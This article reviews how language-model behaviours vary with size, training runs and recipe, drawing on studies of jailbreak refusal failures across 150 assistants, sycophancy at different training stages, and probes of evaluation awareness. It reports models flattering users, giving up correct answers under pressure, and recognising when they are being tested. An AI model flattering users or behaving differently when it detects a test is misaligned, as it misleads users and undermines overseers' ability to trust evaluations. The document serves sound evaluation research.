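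The outliers' weights began to develop abnormally long before their scores fell, but this wasn't a useful early warning, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

Outliers are also a reason to publish every run's score. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) gives an example in which most runs of a recipe succeed and a separate group fails. The average falls between the two groups, where almost no run scores, and reporting the standard deviation alongside it doesn't reveal the gap.

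Even stable runs with similar accuracy answered many questions differently. Agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions settled at a kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Scores on gender bias tests varied a lot between runs, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. A short sycophancy test could also be unreliable.

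### Refusal in 150 models

PolyPythias contains only base models, so it can't show how much refusal varies between assistants. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used the 1-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, which cover 25 datasets with three complete pretraining runs each. They made two assistants from each of the 75 base models, using the same SFT and DPO, including safety training. The two assistants differed only in the post-training seed, which changed the order of the examples.

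Each of the resulting 150 assistants responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests worded to get round safety training. A classifier called WildGuard labelled the refusals. An assistant's failure rate on a request is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals.

Chang and colleagues first asked why some models failed more often than others on average:

| Source | Share of variance in average failure rate | 95% interval | Standard deviation |
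|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12–70% | 3.5 points |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% | 2.7 points |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% | 2.1 points |

The shares allow for the classifier's mistakes, but the standard deviations do not. Data has the largest estimated share, but the intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. The order also depends on the classifier and the prompts. With a different classifier, the shares were 23% for data, 49% for the run and 28% for the post-training seed. On harmless prompts, which a model should answer, the run accounted for 72% of the variance.

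They then asked whether two models failed on the same prompts, by correlating their failure rates across all the prompts:

| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

These correlations are corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 responses. Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. The correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 datasets. Human labels for four of the models also showed a higher correlation between models from the same run.

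### Why the two results don't conflict

The average failure rate and the correlation measure different things. A model's failure rate on a prompt can be split into three parts:

failure rate = model's average + prompt's general difficulty + model's own pattern

The model's own pattern averages to zero across prompts, so it has no effect on the average failure rate. Correlation, in turn, ignores the model's average, because adding 10 points to every prompt leaves it unchanged. The figures below are invented:

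| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data A, first run | 80% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Data A, second run | 60% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Data B | 90% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 60% |

The two models trained on data A have the same average failure rate, but the correlation between their failures is only 0.60. The model trained on data B fails 10 percentage points more often, yet its failures have a correlation of 0.63 with those of each data A model. So the training data can determine how often models fail, even though the cases they fail on depend on the run.

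Testing a single model can mislead. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model trained on each, they got the order of the average failure rates wrong 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per dataset. If a model failed on a particular prompt at least nine times in ten, another model from the same pretraining run did so 75% of the time, and a model from a different run on the same data did so 61% of the time. A developer who retrains a model should therefore repeat the safety tests, even if the recipe hasn't changed.

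Reusing the seed doesn't remove chance variation between runs. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed, on their own hardware. Assistants built from these same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on this dataset than to the 0.985 for a shared run. Giving two recipes the same seed therefore doesn't make them a useful matched pair.

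The study's main limitation is that "data" refers only to pretraining data. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in SFT, assistants from the same base model but with different safety data correlated at only 0.558. The choice of safety data therefore had a larger effect on which prompts a model failed than the pretraining run did. The result doesn't show that chance matters more than the training recipe as a whole. The models were also small, with at most about 1 billion parameters.

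### How many runs a comparison needs

Magnusson and colleagues report that accuracy varied between DataDecide's 1-billion-parameter runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some datasets. Take σ = 2, with n independent runs in each of two cells. The standard error of the difference between the cells' averages is

SE = σ × √(2/n)

With three runs per cell, the standard error is 2 × √(2/3), or 1.6 points. Six runs give only a rough estimate of σ, with four degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96. That is about 4.5 points either way.

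| Runs per cell | Standard error | 95% interval, σ estimated from these runs | 95% interval, σ already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | Cannot be calculated | ±5.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | ±8.6 | ±3.9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | ±4.5 | ±3.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | ±2.9 | ±2.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | ±1.9 | ±1.8 |

Three runs per cell would be too few to distinguish the 4-point difference between small-A and large-A from chance variation, but ten would be enough.

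The last column shows how much a good estimate of σ from elsewhere helps. One way to get such an estimate is to pool the variation within many cells. In the factorial experiment described earlier, Sengupta pooled five runs of one configuration with pairs of runs from 15 others. This gave 19 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of about 2.1, although most configurations had only two runs. The method assumes that runs vary equally in every cell, but the outliers in PolyPythias show that this isn't always true.

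To choose the number of runs in advance, a researcher can use an approximate formula. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% level,

n ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

With σ = 2, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 16 runs per cell. Detecting a 4-point difference takes four runs per cell by the formula, or about six after allowing for the uncertainty in σ.

Estimating an interaction between size and recipe takes more runs. With the standard error given earlier, 2σ/√n, three runs in each of four cells give a confidence interval of about ±5.3 points. Narrowing that to ±2 points takes 16 runs per cell, or 64 models. Training that many is practical for small models but not for large ones, so most experiments that cross size with recipe can detect only large interactions.

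Showing that size makes no difference is just as demanding, because a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few runs. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing a margin too small to matter and claiming equivalence only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within it. With σ = 2 and three runs per cell, that interval extends 3.5 points either way, so even two identical averages couldn't establish equivalence within 3 points. In Knopov's earlier comparison of two training methods, two runs of each had about a 3% chance of passing the test. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs of each, even if the methods were exactly equal.

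A few runs can still be informative when an effect varies little between them. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds. Its method raised the average benchmark score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

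### Where to spend limited compute

More test questions and more responses take the least compute, so they should come first. In Chang and colleagues' study, sampling error contributed only 0.15 points to a model's average failure rate, and further responses would have been wasted. The remaining error comes from training. For B base models with P post-training seeds each, the standard error of a recipe's average is

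SE = √(σ_B²/B + σ_P²/(B × P))

where σ_B is the standard deviation between pretraining runs and σ_P the one between post-training seeds. Using Chang and colleagues' estimates, the designs compare as follows:

| Base models | Post-training seeds for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 12 | 1 | 1.0 point |

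Two base models with one post-training seed each are better than one base model with four post-training seeds. With only one base model, the error cannot fall below 2.7 points, however many post-training seeds are used.

Extra post-training seeds are still worthwhile if they take little compute. The best number per base model is (σ_P/σ_B) × √(compute for pretraining / compute for post-training), which is about eight if pretraining takes 100 times as much compute as post-training. Running eight seeds on each of three base models would reduce the error from 2.0 points to 1.6.

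Whether post-training seeds can replace pretraining seeds depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Reward B makes this base model more sycophantic than reward A does | Post-training, from the same base model under both rewards |
| Reward B does this in base models of this kind | Post-training under both rewards, from several base models |
| Pretraining data B makes models more sycophantic | Pretraining, followed by post-training |
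| Larger models are more sycophantic under this recipe | Pretraining at each size, followed by post-training |

For the first two claims, the researcher should compare the rewards within each base model, which removes much of the variation between pretraining runs. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also uses a shared starting point, to study the last part of pretraining. It trains branches of one pretraining run on different text, then applies the same SFT and DPO to each, with three seeds in the main experiment. These seeds are suitable for comparing the branches, but they can't show whether another pretraining run would give the same answer.

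*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy ranged from 0.672 to 0.692 when the last stage of training was repeated with three seeds from the same starting point. The paper states that this range doesn't measure the variation of the full training pipeline.

Researchers often cannot pretrain a large model several times. They can instead judge a single large run using the standard deviation across repeated small runs, including public ones such as those from DataDecide and PolyPythias. Large models may vary more between runs, though, and both outlier runs in PolyPythias were at its largest model size.

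### Why predictions should come first

Repeated runs don't protect against choosing the analysis after seeing the results. A researcher with two judges, several prompt sets and a few unusual runs to keep or exclude can often find some combination that shows an effect. Adding seeds until a difference becomes significant also produces false positives.

Chang and colleagues wrote down their predictions, and the rules for interpreting them, before each experiment. They expected changing the pretraining data to lower the correlation between models at least as much as changing the pretraining run, but changing the run lowered it more. They also predicted that two assistants from one base model would still fail on similar prompts after training on different safety data. That prediction also failed, so they limited their main claim to models with the same post-training.

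A plan for comparing model sizes should specify the main test and judge, the number of runs, and the smallest difference that matters. It also needs a rule for failed runs. If a researcher drops a large model because its loss spiked but keeps every small model, the large models' average score will rise for a reason unrelated to size.

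## Judging comparisons of closed models and mismatched families

All the designs so far require training models or at least loading their weights. Outsiders can do neither with the closed models that most people use. They can only send prompts to two models and compare the answers, which measures the total difference between small-A and large-B but does not identify its cause.

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol is typical of comparisons between closed models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better on such tasks, but a reader would have to know how the two models differ to work out why.

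### What developers disclose

A system card is a report, mostly about testing, that a developer publishes with a new model. Astra's card covers training in a few general paragraphs. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, adds some facts about the training data.

| What an outsider would need | What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra |
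|---|---|
| Parameters | Nothing |
| Training tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens of text |
| Compute | More than 100,000 GPUs |
| Data | Types of source, collection dates, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among other models |
| Lineage | Not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model |
| Post-training | Reinforcement learning to reason, with few details |

The token figure is the top range on an official form, and even the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on enough text to fall in that range. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes the number of GPUs from the company, but calculating compute also requires the length of the run and the share of that time the chips were working.

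Anthropic similarly describes the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, both from June 2026, as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Neither company publishes parameter counts for these models, and Google hasn't published them for its Gemini Pro and Flash models.

Product names are a poor guide to model size. Anthropic says Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so if Fable 5 refused more biology questions than Mythos 5, the safeguards would explain the difference. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 matches or beats Fable 5 on many tests, so a ranking by product line may not match a ranking by capability, let alone size.

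Price is also a poor guide to model size. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's frontier model and Sol as its efficient one. Sol comes within half a point of Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost. Sol is probably smaller, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model writes and what the company charges.

### What changes besides size

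A new release can differ from the old one in several ways that affect its behaviour:

- *Data and rewards.* OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to changes that run from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. It also used new training against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training.
- *Late corrections.* The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted when the two models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. A refusal rate measured after release therefore partly reflects what the developer happened to test.
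- *The system prompt.* Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the instructions that its app gives the model. Someone testing through the app and someone testing the model without those instructions could reach different conclusions.
- *Recognition of tests.* Anthropic reports much less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but also says that the newer model mentions being tested far more often. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on behaviour. It is still a possible cause of better scores.
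- *The test.* OpenAI revises its questions and graders, and warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards.

A developer's large and small models from the same release may differ in most of these ways too. The small model may also have been trained on the large one's answers, and the large model may use more reasoning tokens before it replies.

### The Gemini audit

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared Google's Pro and Flash models across two generations. Pro is the more capable line and presumably the larger. The audit tested eight Gemini variants on 350 prompts that invite flattery or agreement, such as a demand to call an invented colour a breakthrough. Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: with no added instruction, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a longer procedure for checking the user's claims. Gemini 3.0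 Pro Preview scored the responses from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastically sycophantic).

Averaged over everything, Pro was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 and slightly less so in generation 3.0. The gap looks different on demands for praise with no added instruction, the most revealing part of the audit:

| Prompts and conditions | Generation | Flash | Pro | Pro minus Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
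| All | 2.5 | 1.71 | 1.94 | +0.23 |
| All | 3.0 | 1.53 | 1.46 | −0.06 |
| Demands for praise, no instruction | 2.5 | 3.66 | 4.15 | +0.49 |
| Demands for praise, no instruction | 3.0 | 2.64 | 3.19 (Preview), 3.29 (Low) | +0.55, +0.65 |

The two 3.0 Pro variants are Pro Preview and Pro Low, and the overall average combines them. (Keough calculated the −0.06 before rounding.)

This looks like a two-by-two experiment with an interaction of −0.29 points. Keough reads it as a change from "inverse scaling", in which the larger model does worse, to normal scaling. He suggests this may be because Google adopted DPO or something like it between the generations, though he can't confirm this.

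The reversal itself is doubtful, because on demands for praise Pro was still the more sycophantic model in generation 3.0, by at least as much as before. Each average comes from only about 50 prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but nothing suggests that it reversed.

The overall gap also depends on which instructions the audit added. Pro Preview did 0.35 points better with the short instruction than with the long procedure, while 3.0 Flash did 0.27 points better with the procedure.

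A gap of 0.06 is also small compared with the uncertainty about the judge. DeepSeek V3 scored some of the same responses, and Gemini's scores were about half a point higher than DeepSeek's for the two Pro variants but only 0.02 higher for a separate batch of Flash responses. Keough attributes this to differences in how he collected the batches. Even so, if the offset between judges can vary by half a point, a gap of 0.06 from one judge is weak evidence of a real difference. The judge was also one of the models under test, although Keough found no sign that it favoured its own generation.

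The gap in generation 2.5 is larger and fits the results on praise, so it is more likely to be real. It still has several possible causes:

- Size increased sycophancy under the training recipe of that generation.
- Google post-trained Pro and Flash on different data or with different rewards.
- Flash learned from a teacher model that was less sycophantic than Pro.
- Pro wrote longer answers. Longer answers tended to get higher sycophancy scores (a correlation of 0.18), and Keough didn't control for length.
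- Google trained each model once, and another run would have come out differently.

As in the invented example, the audit gives only the total difference, so a gap of 0.23 is consistent with a positive, zero or negative effect of size. The generation 3.0 figures don't help separate the effect of size from that of the other differences, because both may have changed.

The comparison between generations is more convincing. With no added instruction, the average score was 1.90 in generation 2.0, 2.64 in 2.5 and 2.01 in 3.0. Keough's published intervals are too narrow because he treats repeated uses of the same prompt as independent, but the differences between generations also appear in a test that compares them prompt by prompt. On demands for praise, all three 2.5 models scored higher than all five others. Something they shared probably made them more sycophantic, and since they came in different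 sizes, a change in recipe is a more natural guess than scale.

### Two studies of evaluation awareness

Open-weight models remove some of the uncertainty, because their sizes are public and researchers can inspect their internals. Comparisons between them can still mislead if their training recipes differ, as two studies of evaluation awareness show. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use, so it is a capability, whereas behaving better during tests would be a disposition.

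Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report a power law across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used a linear probe, which looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates two kinds of prompt:

1. Run the model on 203 pairs of examples, one about being tested and one about real use.
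2. At each layer, subtract the average activity for one kind from the average for the other. The difference is the probe's direction.
3. Score 400 new prompts by how far their activity points in that direction.
4. Calculate the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt and a random real-use prompt correctly. Guessing gives 0.5.
5. Keep the layer whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5.

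That distance from 0.5 tended to grow with model size. The models came from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS families. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen 2.5 out of the main analysis because its results looked anomalous and other researchers had found test material in Qwen's training data. They put the Qwen results in an appendix, which shows that awareness does not rise with size in those models.

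The evidence within families is limited. The paper's descriptions list five sizes of Gemma 3 but only two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one of GPT-OSS. Gemma 3 is therefore the only listed family with enough sizes to show the shape of a trend, and its largest model is an outlier. The method may also slightly favour large models, because they usually have more layers and so more chances for one to score well by luck. The distance can't exceed 0.5, so a power law can't hold at every size.

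In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used nearly the same probe on more model sizes per family and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use.

| Family | Parameters | Best AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
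| | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| | 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

As model size increases, awareness goes up and down in Qwen 2.5 and falls steadily in Gemma 2. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. The drop between the 3-billion and 7-billion Qwen models is therefore probably more than test noise, while the difference between the two largest could easily be noise.

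The Qwen figures also show why two sizes per family are too few. Of the 15 possible pairs of Qwen sizes, the larger model has the higher AUROC in seven and the smaller model in eight. A researcher who tested only two Qwen models could therefore have reported that AUROC rises with size or that it falls.

Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of a question, the models were poor at completing the rest, and the test's text was less predictable to them than similar text from the same benchmark. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, though their training data may have included a lot about AI testing in general.

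Manek found that evaluation awareness falls with size in Gemma 2. Whatever the cause, this refutes the claim that awareness rises with size in every family. It doesn't show that size lowers awareness, because the models within a family may differ in more than size. Both Llama 3.2 models came from pruning and distillation, and Manek didn't match the Qwen or Gemma models on training length or post-training. Each size also has only one training run.

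The power law may still hold when all else is equal, but neither study tests this.

### Adjusting for differences between families

Researchers who can't match models often try to adjust for the differences statistically. The most ambitious version comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They wanted to use public models from many families to predict performance on difficult tasks, without training any models themselves. Their method rests on three equations:

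B_i ≈ γ_i · S

S ≈ θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

log[E / (1 − E)] ≈ β · S + α

B_i is a model's result on ordinary benchmark i, S is a short list of underlying capabilities, C is training compute and E is the error rate on the difficult task. The other letters are constants. Only θ_f and ν_f have the subscript f, so only they can differ between families. The method therefore assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so two models with the same S should do equally well on the difficult task, whatever their recipes.

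This works well for capabilities. Across 77 base models from 21 families, three underlying capabilities accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark results. Within families, the most important of the three closely followed the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Using only weaker models, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. They didn't need GPT-4's compute, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed, because the last equation uses only S, which comes from benchmark scores.

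The assumption is much less plausible for dispositions. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents about well-behaved AI changed behaviour a great deal but barely changed capability. A researcher could add a separate constant for each family to the last equation, but this helps only if the recipe shifts behaviour by the same amount at every size in the family. There is no reason to expect that in Qwen3, where the small models had different post-training from the large ones.

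Liu and colleagues instead recorded the recipes of the 92 open models they analyzed. When developers hadn't documented their data, the researchers had the base models generate text from an empty prompt and classified the results. Among models with a known data mix, the share of web-like text in these samples closely tracked the share of web text in the training data (a correlation of 0.92).

They then tested two of the patterns by training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures. The runs largely confirmed that 15% to 25% code is a good compromise between programming and language tasks. Results were more mixed for the other pattern, that more web text goes with less truthful answers. Accuracy fell as expected, but a more sensitive measure was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. Studies of dispositions could sensibly follow the same order, using observational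 data to choose what to test in a controlled experiment.

Comparing models from different periods can also reveal the influence of recipes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of post-trained models to estimate the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. The boundary barely moved on four of six benchmarks. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept exceeding it, so scores rose at the same pretraining compute. Better recipes are the likely reason, but "recipe" here includes any extra compute that developers used for post-training.

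### What adjustment can't fix

A regression with few families can look more informative than it is. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many assignments, such as which person has which task, a model can keep track of. They used 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters and fitted

log(capacity) = a + b·log(parameters) + c·recipe + error

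The recipe variable is 0 for older models and 1 for modern ones. The estimate of b, the coefficient on size, was 0.818, with a 95% interval from 0.697 to 1.206, so size seems to matter. The estimate of c, the coefficient on recipe, was 0.123, with an interval from −0.521 to 0.363. That interval includes zero, so recipe might not matter.

But only three of the 11 models were modern, and they all came from four families, two old and two modern. The interval for c is also wide, running from 41% less capacity to 44% more if the logarithms are natural. Ravulapalli and Chadha themselves call the null result weak.

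A coarser test on 29 models of up to 12 billion parameters gave a very different impression. Older models could typically handle 3 assignments and modern ones 16. In Pythia, capacity stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 3 at the smallest size to 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. Size may help under one recipe and not the other. The regression can't show this because it has no interaction term, so it gives both recipes the same slope.

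Causes that nobody recorded are a deeper problem. Suppose that a behaviour really follows

Y = a + b·x + c·z

where x is the logarithm of model size (to base 10) and z is an ingredient that the researcher doesn't know about. If z rises by d for each tenfold increase in size, a regression on size alone will on average estimate a slope of b + c·d instead of b.

Suppose size has no effect on flattery, so b is zero. Each round of preference training adds 5 points, and developers give their models two more rounds for each tenfold increase in size. The regression will then estimate that flattery rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase. Adding more models of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

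Recording the number of rounds solves the problem only if models of the same size had different numbers of rounds. If every developer adds two rounds with each tenfold increase in model size, no regression can separate the effect of size from that of rounds. Separating them requires training a large model with fewer rounds or a small one with more.

### What these comparisons are good for

A comparison of finished models covers the systems people use, including their system prompts and filters. If a new release flatters users more than the old one, users are worse off whatever the cause, and the developer should look into it. In Keough's audit, demands for praise drew far more sycophancy than requests for help with something unethical (3.27 against 1.72 with no added instruction), which suggests where to look. The short instruction was a partial remedy that reduced the average score across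 all prompts from 2.21 to 1.16, and anyone who builds on these models can try it.

A finding about finished models can also rule out a general claim, as Manek's did. A trend that appears in several families with very different recipes is harder to attribute to any one recipe, although developers copy each other's methods.

### What developers could disclose or test

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their recipes secret, but they could answer the most useful questions without revealing much:

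- How many times more parameters and training compute does the new model have than the old one?
- Do the large and small models share their pretraining data, post-training data and reward models?
- Did either model learn from the other's outputs, or from the same teacher?
- Which exact version, system prompt and reasoning setting did each test use?

They could also run the missing comparison themselves. A developer with an old and a new base model can apply both versions of its post-training to each:

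| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | The old release | Not normally trained |
| New base model | Not normally trained | The new release |

Filling the two empty cells requires no new pretraining and would show how much of a change came from the base model, how much from post-training, and how much from the combination. The base model's effect would still include both size and pretraining data, so separating those would require training a smaller base model on the new data. OpenAI's published experiments on midtraining and on reasoning about graders show that a company can release such findings while keeping the recipe private. An outside evaluator with confidential access, as METR had for Claude Opus 4.6, could check that the comparison was fair.

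### Questions to ask when someone says that a behaviour "scales"

1. What does "scale" mean here: parameters, training tokens, compute, or just a price or product name?
2. How many sizes does each family have, and does the trend appear within families or only when the researcher pools them?
3. What else did the developer change along with size? Did the small models learn from the large ones?
4. Did the researcher leave out any models, and was the rule for doing so fixed before the results came in?
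5. How many training runs are behind each point on the graph?
6. Does the trend survive a different judge, set of prompts or system prompt?
7. Could the smallest models do the task at all, and could the largest tell that it was a test?
8. If the analysis adjusts for recipe, how many families does it cover, and do any models of the same size have different recipes?
9. Has the trend correctly predicted a model that came out after the researcher fitted it?

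## Tracing sycophancy to model size or training stage

Researchers have studied sycophancy, or pleasing users at the expense of truth or good advice, with almost every design covered so far. They have traced it to model size, pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. Some of the disagreement comes from the designs. Some comes from the word itself, which covers several behaviours:

- *Agreeing with opinions.* Users describe their politics and ask which of two policies is better, and the model picks the one they would favour.
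- *Giving up correct answers.* The user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, or objects after the model has answered correctly, and the model gives way.
- *Flattering in advice.* The model praises a poor poem because the user wrote it, or assures someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong.

### Early studies of closed models

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic varied model size from 810 million to 52 billion parameters and RLHF from none to 1,000 steps. Each question began with a user's biography and ended with two options. Larger models agreed with the user more often, and the largest did so on more than 90% of questions about philosophy and about research on language processing. Pretrained models agreed about as often as models trained with RLHF.

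A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist asked OpenAI's base models the questions about language research and found little or no sycophancy at any size. Only some of the later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), however, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google found that sycophancy increased with both model size and instruction tuning, a form of SFT. In Google's PaLM base models, agreement rose by about 20 percentage points from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters and by another 10 at 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it further, by about 26 points in the smallest model.

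Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured sycophancy in Anthropic's Claude 2 during reinforcement learning. As training progressed, the model more often gave kinder feedback on arguments the user liked and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Both forms of sycophancy were already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages probably contributed.

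| Study | Sizes | Training conditions | Part of the size-by-recipe grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | 810 million to 52 billion | 0 to 1,000 steps of RLHF | All of it, for one recipe at several doses |
| nostalgebraist | Several, undisclosed | Base, plus some unmatched later models | Size under the base recipe only |
| Wei and colleagues | 8, 62 and 540 billion | Base and instruction-tuned | All six cells |
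| Sharma and colleagues | One, undisclosed | Several points in reinforcement learning | Training at one size only |

The two full grids gave conflicting results on training, but one varied RLHF and the other varied instruction tuning. RLHF could have little effect on a behaviour that instruction tuning increases. The conflict over base models is harder to explain, since nostalgebraist used some of Perez's questions. Differences in pretraining data or in how the questions were presented could be the cause. Outsiders can't check because all these models were closed, and the Gemini audit has the same problem.

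Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause of sycophancy in human preferences. In 15,000 comparisons, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic response higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes less often. So a reward model that sometimes favours sycophancy doesn't always increase it. The effect also depends on how training uses the reward and how the model behaved beforehand.

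### Three open models by stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models stage by stage in November 2026: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model.

Three tests measured sycophancy. SycEval challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the score used here counts the correct answers the model abandoned. The opinion test uses questions from Perez and colleagues. ELEPHANT asks for personal advice and scores whether the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

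| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given up | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
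| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 85% of the final model's score. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

The table supports a narrower conclusion. Three of the four increases are in Olmo 3, where preference training raised the score on every test. Among the stages after SFT, Olmo 3's RLVR stage produced the largest increase, 11.7 points on opinions. Compared with the base models, SFT raised sycophancy in advice by 27 to 35 points but reduced the share of correct answers given up by 8 to 18 points.

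The 85% figure also understates the importance of the later stages, because a model that ignored the user would still agree about half the time on the opinion test. If only agreement above 50% counts, Olmo 3 had 50% of its final sycophancy before any post-training and 68% after SFT.

SmolLM3's scores show why the choice of starting checkpoint matters. After midtraining, which came between the base checkpoint and SFT, the model abandoned 24.5% of its correct answers, a smaller share than the base model. SFT then raised the share to 53.4%. SFT therefore seems to have reduced the behaviour compared with the base model, but it more than doubled the share from the midtrained checkpoint.

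With three models of similar size and three different recipes, this study can say almost nothing about size.

### Separating the push from the gap

All the scores for correct answers count how often a model changes its answer. That depends on both how strongly the user's claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer. In October 2026, Yao, Parihar and colleagues measured the two separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with and without an added claim such as "I think the answer is B".

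Let p₀ be a model's probabilities without the claim and p₁ its probabilities with it. For the model's original answer a and the suggested answer x,

gap₀ = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

gap₁ = log p₁(a) − log p₁(x)

push = gap₀ − gap₁

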